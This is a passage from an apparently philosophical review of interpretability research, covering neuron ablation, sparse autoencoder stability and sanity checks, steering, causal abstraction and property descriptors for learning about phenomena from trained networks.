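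*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks neurons in language models in two ways that correspond closely to Freiesleben's two tests. One ranking measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the type of text. The other measures how much the probability of the right answer falls when the researchers silence the neuron. The paper notes that the rankings can disagree, because the first doesn't measure what the model does with the neuron.

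*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes further checks for neurons that supposedly explain why a model makes things up. One is to repeat the search on resampled data. If two searches each select 10 neurons and share 8, the overlap is 8 out of 12 distinct neurons, or 0.67, which is below the paper's threshold of 0.7. Another is to check whether the selected neurons have close matches outside the group. If many do, the search may have chosen almost arbitrarily among neurons that carry the same signal.

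### Räz's reading and the demand for falsifiable hypotheses

Freiesleben reports that the philosopher Tim Räz takes a more favourable view of the early methods. Räz considered activation maximisation, network dissection and concept activation vectors together. Combining methods helps when they have different weaknesses. For example, a label that a person assigned to a generated picture is more credible if the unit also matches regions that other people marked in photographs.

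Neither of these two methods tests how the network uses the unit. Concept activation vectors do test an effect on the output, but for a direction that usually involves many units. Agreement among all three methods would therefore be stronger evidence that the network has the concept than that a single unit stands for it.

Leavitt and Morcos think the field's main problem is that its claims are too vague to be falsified. Their first example is the claim that selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function, which no experiment could refute. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they might exist without doing anything. A better prediction is that removing them will lower accuracy. The strongest version specifies which inputs will be affected and by how much. For example, removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects,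 and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons.

The strongest version of these tests also includes the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on patterns across many neurons. If so, removing a direction that combines several neurons should do more damage than removing any single curve neuron. But there are infinitely many directions and a limited number of neurons, so a researcher who searches for the most damaging direction will very probably find one that does more damage than any single neuron on the pictures used in the search. To be convincing, the direction would have to do clearly more damage on new pictures, without making the network worse at recognising things that have no curves.

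## Learned features as a replacement for neurons

A researcher who finds that single units respond to several unrelated things can still look for one part per concept somewhere other than in single units. In the earlier network that mixes wheels and windows across two units, each concept still has its own direction, (0.71, 0.71) for wheels and (0.71, −0.71) for windows. Anyone who knew these directions could read the network almost as easily as one with a separate unit for each concept.

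In this research, a feature is a direction or other pattern in the activations that researchers hypothesize represents one concept. Ilyas and colleagues used the word more broadly.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each list of activations *x* from only a few of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps like this:

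$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder calculates a strength for every entry in the dictionary, using a function σ such as ReLU. The decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds everything up, along with a constant. The directions are the columns of the table *W*<sub>dec</sub>. In the simplest version, training minimises this loss:

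$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, which encourages the autoencoder to use few of them, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The example of wheels and windows shows why the penalty might lead to concepts. A picture with only wheels has the activations (0.71, 0.71). A dictionary with entries along the wheel and window directions can rebuild them with the wheel entry alone, at a strength of 1. A dictionary with entries along the units' own axes needs two entries at 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the concept dictionary has the lower penalty. It has the lower penalty across many pictures only because wheels and windows seldom occur together. A picture with both has the activations (1.41, 0), for which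 the concept dictionary needs a total of 2 and the other one only 1.41.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 entries for a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 activations, and allowed 80 to 320 entries to be active at a time. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

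To find out what a learned feature represents, researchers collect texts that activate it and have a language model describe what the texts have in common. A second model then uses the description to guess which new texts activate the feature. If it guesses well, that is evidence that the feature coactivates with the described concept. To test the feature's functional role, a researcher can subtract its contribution from the activations, run the rest of the network, and check whether the concept's effect on the output disappears while unrelated abilities remain.

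Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers often claim more than such tests can support. Predicting when an entry is active from its description shows a correlation, and an ablation shows an effect on the prompts tested. Neither rules out other dictionaries that would pass the same tests. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, an entry that seems to stand for sentiment might stand for topic or for both.

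Uniqueness matters more for learned features than for neurons, because a neuron is part of the network whatever it means, while a dictionary entry is part of the autoencoder. We can treat the entry as part of the original network only if we have some reason to think a different autoencoder would also have found it.

### Larger dictionaries have different entries

Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided into smaller ones). They compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They measured how alike two entries are by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

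In one comparison, 657 of the 1,536 features in a dictionary had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding unmatched features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve how well it reconstructed the activations, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete.

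Other entries in larger dictionaries seemed to combine entries from smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it needs only one. Training a dictionary to use few entries for each input therefore favours the combinations, even if the network always represents colour and shape separately.

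To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

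The lack of atoms damages the argument about human concepts less than the lack of completeness does. People have the concept of Einstein as well as the concepts of a scientist and of Germany, and nobody thinks one of these must be an illusion because it is related to the others. But a researcher who finds an "Einstein" entry can't tell whether the network has that concept or whether the autoencoder merely combined several concepts to use fewer entries. She would have found different parts with another dictionary size, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

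### Different random seeds

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different dictionaries of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They looked for the best one-to-one matching between the two dictionaries. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

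In dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42% of the entries were shared. In dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

Some of the entries without partners were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its best match in a second dictionary responded to something entirely different. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

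Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reached a more favourable result by measuring how often each dictionary entry recurs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each entry of one dictionary in the other 95, comparing only the decoder directions. They called an entry stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it had a match in at most 5%.

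| Type of autoencoder | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The answer therefore depends heavily on the type of autoencoder, as Paulo and Belrose also found. Longer training helps, but about 8% of the TopK entries were still unstable after ten billion tokens, ten times the usual amount.

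Stable entries also contribute more to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of entries and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. Because unstable entries are active less often, they removed four of them for every stable one, but removing the stable entries still did much more damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable entries and 11% of those of stable entries. Descriptions of stable entries more often concerned phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics.

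The most encouraging result comes from a control in which Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable entries fell sharply, so stability must reflect something that GPT-2 acquired in training. High scores for automatic descriptions don't provide the same assurance, because entries from the random model could also get them.

### Why an entry can fail to come back

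A dictionary entry that appears in one autoencoder but not another may still be part of a real structure in the network. Suppose a network represents a two-dimensional quantity in a plane within its activations. One autoencoder might cover the plane with three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Combining the arrows in either set can reach every point in the plane, but the closest arrows from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5. By the usual standard, none of the arrows match, even though both autoencoders found the same plane.

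Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset to check that this can happen. Of its 100 true directions, 80 could point anywhere in a 32-dimensional space and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable entries of different dictionaries also occupied much the same region.

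This explains the instability well, but it doesn't justify interpreting the entries one at a time. If the seed determines which entries we get, a name for one of them reflects the seed as well as the network. The region they share also takes up about 60% of the available dimensions by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, so it can hardly represent a single concept.

Entries with matching directions might not have the same function either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes checking whether removing an entry has the same effect on the output as removing its partner from a second dictionary. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passes this test in layer 11 than in layer 6. The paper leaves open whether both entries in a passing pair would also be given the same name, the question that matters most for human concepts.

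### Known answers and random dictionaries

Since nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the right number of entries, both in total and active at once. When every direction was equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none, and one found only 3, even though all three explained about two-thirds of the variance.

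When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK autoencoders recovered 43% of the directions and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. All four types explained about 71% of the variance and mostly found the common directions. An autoencoder is therefore likely to miss a human concept that seldom comes up, such as "bassoon".

TopK did best here even though it was the least stable type in the table above. JumpReLU entries reappear more often in GPT-2, but JumpReLU recovered far fewer of the true directions in the artificial data. The two settings differ in many ways, so I wouldn't make too much of the contrast.

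An entry that keeps coming back could still be a habit of the autoencoder and not a part of the network.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with versions whose directions were partly or wholly random. In the "frozen" version, the decoder's directions kept their random starting values. In the "soft-frozen" version, training could change each direction as long as its similarity to the starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. Descriptions of the soft-frozen version's features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. Some of its features had recognisable themes, such as future events and deadlines.

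They also tested whether the entries help edit what a model knows. A researcher replaces some of the entry strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", hoping that the model will place Paris in Japan but still expect Parisians to speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74, frozen ones 0.57 to 0.62, and soft-frozen ones up to 0.78.

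These comparisons are less damaging than they look. An edit that did nothing would score 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone, an average of 0.5, so the frozen version is only a little better than doing nothing, while the ordinary one is clearly better. The soft-frozen version isn't very random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value, so training can change it substantially. Its encoder can also learn when each entry should be active.

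Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general. The criticism is fair, particularly for descriptions. If nearly random directions score almost as well as the ordinary ones, the score can't show that the network itself uses the ordinary ones.

### Steering

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration that an entry can control a model. They found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they set its strength far above its usual range, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions and even identified itself as the bridge. Directions found by other methods can also have strong effects. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues in which steering along a direction made language models refuse requests.

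This kind of steering passes part of the functional test, because changing the entry changes what the concept contributes to the output. But it doesn't show that the model depends on the entry when it discusses the bridge without steering. A model might represent the bridge in many ways, and extreme steering along any of them could produce the same effect. Joshi and colleagues also point to cases in which a direction predicts a property accurately, but steering along it doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

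Some entries also seem to have counterparts in other models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Junxuan Wang and colleagues that found matching entries in language models with different architectures. Longon and colleagues similarly found that networks agree more once an autoencoder has separated their overlapping concepts. These results are evidence that networks share features, but not that people share them too.

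### The strong feature hypothesis

Even if autoencoders became perfectly stable, reading a network entry by entry would still require its concepts to be directions. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak version of this idea from a strong one. The weak version holds that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and Smith thinks the evidence for it is good. The strong version holds that they represent all or nearly all of their features this way. Many researchers also assume that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation.

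If the strong version and this further assumption were both true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Researchers could then go through the catalogue to check that a model is safe. Smith, who works on autoencoders at Google DeepMind, doubts this is possible.

A computation can need parts that don't represent anything outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would probably find no pattern. To understand the counter, she would have to know how the rest of the network uses it.

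Smith also borrows an argument about tacit knowledge from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program could look up an explicit rule for how knights move, or it could have a collection of habits that together produce only legal knight moves, with no part that encodes the rule. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that looked up a rule for applying every rule would never finish. A program could therefore know how knights move without having a direction that represents the rule.

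One reply is that tacit knowledge usually produces explicit results. Even if nothing in the program represents the rule, something may well represent the squares the knight can reach, and a researcher can learn a lot from that. Smith accepts that autoencoders can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. This reply is enough for someone who wants to find a few important concepts, but it doesn't support the premise that every learned concept sits in an identifiable part, so a researcher still couldn't be sure that nothing is missing.

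A feature's meaning may also depend on where the network uses it. Smith studied how small models handle relative clauses and found features that seemed to indicate whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of the same features looked much more specialised in the examples that activated them most across a whole dataset. Neither interpretation is obviously right, which is a problem for anyone who wants each part of a trained model to have one fixed meaning.

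### Matching any network to any algorithm

If concepts aren't always directions, we could look for other patterns as well. Leask and colleagues cite some reason to do so, a study by Joshua Engels and colleagues in which GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the search becomes meaningless if we allow every possible pattern.

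The proof concerns causal abstraction, a strict form of the functional test. The researcher proposes an algorithm the network might be using and a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. She then checks whether changing a variable in the network has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm.

For example, suppose a network receives four numbers and should output yes if the statements "*a* equals *b*" and "*c* equals *d*" are both true or both false, and no otherwise. The proposed algorithm evaluates each statement and then compares the results. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 3, the first statement is false and the second is true, so the answer is no. The researcher then runs the network on 6, 6, 1 and 2 and copies the activity that supposedly represents the first statement's truth value into the original run. The first statement should now count as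 true, so the answer should change to yes. If such swaps always produce the answer the algorithm predicts, the network seems to implement the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues showed that a complicated enough map can make the swaps work for any network and any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations. The map can then, in effect, recover the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and set new activations that produce the right answer. The network only has to be able to produce each possible answer.

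An experiment confirmed this on a task in which a language model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With nonlinear maps, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do the task. A researcher who accepted any map could therefore wrongly conclude that an untrained network had learned a human concept.

Linear maps don't have this problem. The directions of a sparse autoencoder are linear parts of the activations, so the proof doesn't undermine them. But researchers who consider only directions may miss concepts that a network uses. To allow nonlinear maps, they need some other limit on how complicated a map can be, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set one.

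A practical reply is to compare trained and random networks, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with dictionaries. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progresses, simpler maps are enough to make the swaps work perfectly, so training does seem to bring the network closer to the algorithm. This supports the claim that training makes a concept easier to extract, though that claim still needs a random network as the baseline.

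### Building readable parts in

Researchers can also stop searching for readable parts and train the network to have them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues did this in 2020 with concept bottleneck models, which make every prediction in two steps:

$$\hat{c} = g(x) \qquad \hat{y} = h(\hat{c})$$

The first part of the network, *g*, turns a picture into a short list of concepts chosen by people, such as a bird's wing colour and the shape of its beak. The second part, *h*, predicts the species from this list alone. The training pictures need labels for both the concepts and the species, and the loss counts errors in both. If the model gets the beak shape wrong, a person can correct that entry and see whether the predicted species changes.

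This nearly guarantees that the concept units pass both tests of representation, because the loss directly rewards coactivation and all information must pass through them to reach the prediction. The guarantee is incomplete because a unit for "red wings" might output 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another, and *h* could use the difference to tell them apart. Rounding the outputs to yes or no would prevent this but would also discard information that might be useful.

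The accuracy of a network restricted to a list of human concepts depends on how good the list is. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks at grading knee X-rays and identifying birds, where experts already have good lists of what to look for. However, someone has to label every concept, and the network can't use a pattern that nobody thought to include. That is a serious limit if useful patterns without names are as common as Freiesleben suspects.

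Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different approach in late 2025. Without supplying a list of concepts, they trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a string in computer code with the right quotation mark, they could isolate small circuits whose parts they understood. These weight-sparse transformers were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. Making them larger improved the tradeoff between capability and interpretability, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than leading language models have.

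Neither approach is evidence that ordinary networks rediscover human concepts. A concept bottleneck model has a unit for beak shape because its designers labelled beak shape in the training data, and it would have had a unit for any other attribute they labelled instead. A concept that turns up in a weight-sparse transformer is more interesting, because nobody specified it. But it shows what a network learns when its connections are restricted, which ordinary training doesn't do. To show that an ordinary network learns the same concept, a researcher would have to find it in one trained on the same text and check that removing it does the same damage.

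## Reading the model as a whole instead of unit by unit

Freiesleben and colleagues think researchers can learn about the world from a network without knowing what any of its parts stands for. They start from holistic representationality, so they interpret the network's input-output function rather than its units. Their method would work just as well if the network used concepts nobody has ever thought of and spread each one over all its units, so it does not depend on any of the four premises about human concepts. It still requires a network that predicts well, and inputs and outputs that mean something to the researcher.

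### What a well-trained network approximates

A network that predicts well comes close to the optimal predictor, but the optimal predictor depends on the loss. Suppose three pupils with identical attributes get 8, 10 and 15 in mathematics. A network has to predict the same grade for all three because it receives the same inputs. If it predicts their mean, 11, the squared errors add up to 26, compared with 29 if it predicts their median, 10. The median does better on absolute errors, which add up to 7, compared with 8 for the mean.

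Freiesleben and colleagues list the optimal predictors for four standard losses, where *Y* is the outcome and *X* stands for all the inputs.

| Task | Loss | Optimal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a number | Squared error | Mean of *Y* given *X* |
| Predict a number | Absolute error | Median of *Y* given *X* |
| Choose a category | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | Most probable category given *X* |
| Give probabilities for categories | KL divergence (a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones) | *P(Y \| X)* |

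*P(Y | X)* is the probability of each outcome given the inputs. All four optimal predictors can be derived from it, but only the one for the last loss recovers it completely. A model that outputs only the most probable category gives the same answer whether a tumour has a 51% or a 99% chance of being malignant.

For squared error, a short equation shows why better predictions bring a network closer to the optimal predictor:

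$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat m(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-m(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m(X)-m(X))^2\big]$$

Here *m* is the optimal predictor and *m̂* is the trained network. The first term on the right is the error that even the optimal predictor makes, because pupils with the same attributes get different grades. The second term is the average squared distance between the network and the optimal predictor, and training can reduce only this term.

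We can't tell from the total error how large each part is. The grades network has an error of 8.9. If 8 of that is unavoidable, its predictions typically differ from the optimal ones by about 0.95 grade points. If only 4 is unavoidable, they typically differ by about 2.2.

### Turning a question into a property descriptor

Freiesleben and colleagues define a property descriptor as a procedure that takes a model and returns an answer to a question about the phenomenon. It must return the correct answer for the optimal predictor, and it must be continuous, so that a model close enough to the optimal predictor gives an answer close to the correct one. They construct and apply a property descriptor in five steps, using the example of a researcher who wants to know how language skill relates to math skill.

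She first asks for the average mathematics grade among pupils with a given Portuguese grade, which she writes as *E[Y | X<sub>p</sub>]*.

Next, she checks whether the optimal predictor could answer this question. It uses all the attributes, so she has to average its predictions over the others:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\big[m(X) \mid X_p\big]$$

Suppose three-quarters of the pupils with a 12 in Portuguese have never failed a class, and the optimal predictor predicts a mathematics grade of 11 for them. The other quarter have failed one class, and it predicts a 7 for them. The average prediction for pupils with a 12 in Portuguese is then 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 7 = 10.

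She has to use the mix of pupils who get 12. If 40% of all pupils have failed a class, using the whole school's mix would give 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 7 = 9.4, which is not the average among pupils with 12. Many common interpretation methods make a similar substitution by changing one input without regard to the others, which can produce combinations that no real pupil has.

In the third step, she applies the same averaging to the trained network because she doesn't have the optimal predictor. This procedure is her property descriptor, and statisticians call the resulting curve a conditional partial dependence plot.

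She then has to estimate the curve from a limited number of pupils. For each Portuguese grade, she averages the network's predictions for the pupils who have it. To get more cases, she adds six copies of the data, with every Portuguese grade shifted up or down by one, two or three points. Her reason is that pupils' performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. But a pupil who got 9 can then stand in for one who got 12, with no change in the pupil's other attributes. If pupils with 9 and 12 differ in other ways, the copies will distort the curve.

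The last step is to work out how wrong the answer could be. Freiesleben and colleagues separate two errors:

$$\text{model error} = d\big(g(m),\,g(\hat m)\big) \qquad \text{estimation error} = d\big(g(\hat m),\,\hat g(\hat m)\big)$$

The property descriptor is *g*, its estimate from the available data is *ĝ*, and *d* measures the distance between two answers. Suppose the correct answer for a Portuguese grade of 12 is 10. The network's average prediction for all pupils with that grade would be 10.6, but for those in the data it is 10.4. With squared distances, the model error is 0.36 and the estimation error is 0.04. More data about pupils' attributes would reduce the estimation error, but only a better network would reduce the model error.

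### Where the answer about grades is reliable

Freiesleben and colleagues resampled the data to see how much the curve varied between samples. Between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17, the mathematics grade rises clearly with the Portuguese grade, and the 95% confidence band is narrow. Outside this range the band is wide, mostly because of model error. Very few pupils scored below 8, so the network had little data there. The relationship looks weaker at both ends of the curve, but this may be due to the lack of data.

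Even the narrow part of the band depends on Freiesleben and colleagues' assumption that the learning algorithm is unbiased, which they call "unfortunately not testable". Unbiased means that networks trained on many different samples would on average equal the optimal predictor. Suppose the true relationship is U-shaped but the algorithm always produces something close to a straight line. The band would then be narrow around the wrong curve, because it only measures how much the networks differ from one another.

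The example also doesn't need a neural network, because the researcher knows both grades for every pupil and could average the actual mathematics grades instead of the predicted ones. Freiesleben and colleagues don't claim that machine learning is necessary here. They recommend their method when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are expensive to measure or lie in the future. A hospital might have records for a million patients but know the outcome of a rare operation for only a thousand. A network trained on those thousand could predict some of the missing outcomes, as long as the other patients are similar.

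### Auditing a model and learning from it

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish this kind of inference from a model audit, in which an auditor distrusts the model and compares it with known facts or with legal and ethical standards. Scientists who make this kind of inference trust the model enough to learn something new from it.

A single unit can matter to the auditor even if it represents nothing in the phenomenon. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, and one of its units responds to a mark that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of each image. A medical researcher can't learn about pneumonia from that unit, but an auditor needs to find it because the network may fail at a hospital with a different scanner.

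Drawing conclusions from a model is still connected to auditing it. Freiesleben and colleagues think scientists should rely on a model only after several rounds of auditing and improvement. Scientists using their method can draw conclusions without interpreting units, but if some faults are visible only inside the network, they may still depend on someone else having examined the units.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, similarly distinguishes model-directed from world-directed interpretation. He thinks people easily slip from one to the other because "representation" has two senses. AI researchers usually use the word in a functional sense, for an internal pattern that helps a system do something. Philosophers of science usually use it in a relational sense, in which a model represents a target by resembling or corresponding to it.

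Duede gives the example of a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat absorbed or released when they form from their elements. Its developers observed that the first layer grouped elements by their position in the periodic table and that later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the domain. Duede objects that this conclusion assumes the layers represent chemistry in the relational sense, which the developers would have to show.

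He accepts that a network as a whole represents its target, because its inputs and outputs stand for things in the world. But he compares the network to a highly idealised model, such as one that simulates a flowing liquid using grid points and time steps. Such a model can reproduce the overall flow, but it would be a mistake to conclude that real liquids move on a grid.

Duede claims that we have no general reason to interpret units as parts of the target, which leaves room for exceptions. The units that matched DNA patterns are good candidates, because biologists had independent evidence that those patterns matter in cells. We would need similar evidence from outside the network before treating a unit with an unfamiliar pattern as a biological discovery.

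Even within the functional sense, *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that a system merely carries, information in a format it could use, and information it actually uses. For example, signals from the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before that information is easy to use. An auditor who finds that a network's activations reveal a patient's sex therefore still has to check whether the network's diagnoses depend on that information.

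### Associations, causes and inputs without meaning

The researcher's curve shows which grades go together, but not what would happen if the school offered tutoring in Portuguese. Pupils with educated parents might do better in both subjects, in which case tutoring in one might not improve grades in the other. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that supervised learning captures only associations, and that causal conclusions need experiments or further assumptions.

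The average of 9.4 was wrong for the researcher's original question, but with the right assumptions it can answer a causal one. Suppose that past failures are the only thing that affects both grades, and that the Portuguese grade doesn't affect past failures. If an intervention gave every pupil 12 in Portuguese, we should then expect an average of 9.4 in mathematics, because the intervention wouldn't change how many pupils had failed a class. An estimate of 10 would be too high, since pupils who reach 12 without help have failed less often. But the researcher can't learn from the network whether these assumptions are true.

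Images are harder because individual pixels mean nothing on their own. It makes sense to ask how the Portuguese grade relates to the mathematics grade, but not how the brightness of a single pixel relates to cars. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that someone has to translate between concepts and pixels, and suggest that deep learning may help. If that means finding concepts inside a network, the approach again depends on some of the disputed premises.

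People can sometimes connect a human concept to the data themselves, for example by marking which photographs contain wheels. A researcher could then compare a classifier's average predictions for photographs with and without wheels. The network wouldn't need to have the concept of a wheel, so this method doesn't depend on the claim that learning algorithms rediscover human concepts. However, it requires a lot of labelling and works only for concepts that someone has thought to label.

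Language models raise a further problem. They learn to predict the next token, so they approximate facts about text. A property descriptor can show what people tend to write, whether or not it is true.

### Evidence that connects a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) also argues that we can learn about a phenomenon from a model whose inner workings we don't know. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which places two kinds of coin on a grid. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coins move. The board ends up segregated, even though each coin would stay where it is with only 30% of its neighbours like itself.

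To learn from this result, we don't need to know whether a person moved the coins or which programming language a computer used. But by itself, the model shows only how segregation could arise. To explain segregation in real cities, we need evidence that people move for similar reasons, and researchers found limited evidence of this years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding phenomena with neural networks is link uncertainty, not the networks' complexity or opacity.

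The comparison overlooks that Schelling wrote the rule for moving the coins, so he knew what to look for in real cities. Nobody writes the rule that a network learns, and unless we know at least roughly what it is, we can't tell which connection between the model and the world needs evidence. In later work, Sullivan writes that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on, not its inner details. A property descriptor can help identify these features if the inputs are grades and ages. But to discover that an image classifier relies on snow, a researcher needs either well-chosen test pictures or some knowledge of what happens inside the network.

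Oh builds on Sullivan and on Freiesleben and colleagues to defend post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce after training a model. He discusses a serious criticism, a 2024 proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that common methods for scoring the importance of inputs, such as SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Oh replies that methods designed for a specific task can be more reliable, and that an imperfect explanation can still suggest a hypothesis for scientists to test.

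This is a good defence when scientists can carry out the test. If an explanation suggests that a protein predicts a disease, and a study of new patients confirms it, the evidence comes from the study, so it matters little that the explanation was only approximate. If nobody can do the study, the explanation has to be the evidence, and its errors matter much more.

### Whether a generic network represents anything

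In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) doubts that a generic network represents its phenomenon even as a whole. On many philosophical accounts, a model represents something because its users match parts of the model to parts of the world. Users of a generic network only supply the inputs, receive a prediction and draw a conclusion from it. Kieval thinks probing or changing the network's activations doesn't solve this problem, because these methods mainly explain the network rather than the phenomenon.

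Other accounts require only that scientists can justify their inferences from the model to the world. Kieval worries that if any inference from one thing to another counts as representation, the idea becomes trivial. He thinks theory can provide a better justification when it guides a network's design. For example, the designers of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, used the fact that the direct distance between two amino acids can't be longer than a detour through a third. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization" because it connects the network to knowledge about proteins without assigning a meaning to any unit.

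The grades network has no such design, so Kieval would presumably deny that it represents how language skill relates to mathematics. Freiesleben and colleagues could drop the word "represent" and keep most of their method. If the network is close enough to the optimal predictor, their property descriptor will give nearly the right answer whether or not we call the network a representation.

Kieval's argument matters more when conditions change. The grades came from two schools in one region of Portugal, so the model's low error on other pupils from those schools is weak evidence that it would be accurate for pupils in Lisbon. The rule about distances, by contrast, holds for every protein.

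### How the network computes its answer

Even a perfect property descriptor wouldn't explain how a network arrives at its predictions. Networks that work very differently can produce the same outputs, and Williams and colleagues describe this as a common reason for examining a network's internals. For example, a classifier that recognizes wolves by the animal itself and one that relies on the snow could have identical average predictions over a set of photographs but disagree about a wolf on grass.

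A researcher studying the photographs might not care about this difference, but an engineer who wants to use one of the classifiers would. Williams and colleagues argue that knowing how a mechanism works also helps people change what it does. An engineer who knows how a network detects snow has some idea what to change, whereas one who knows only that its answers vary with snow may have to retrain it without knowing whether that will work.

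They don't think this makes tests of the whole network worse, because unusual mistakes are evidence about how the network works. Suppose a network adds long numbers correctly except when it has to carry a digit across several columns. It probably adds most columns separately and handles carrying in some limited way. A researcher who knows this can look for the part that carries digits and predict which sums will go wrong if she removes it.
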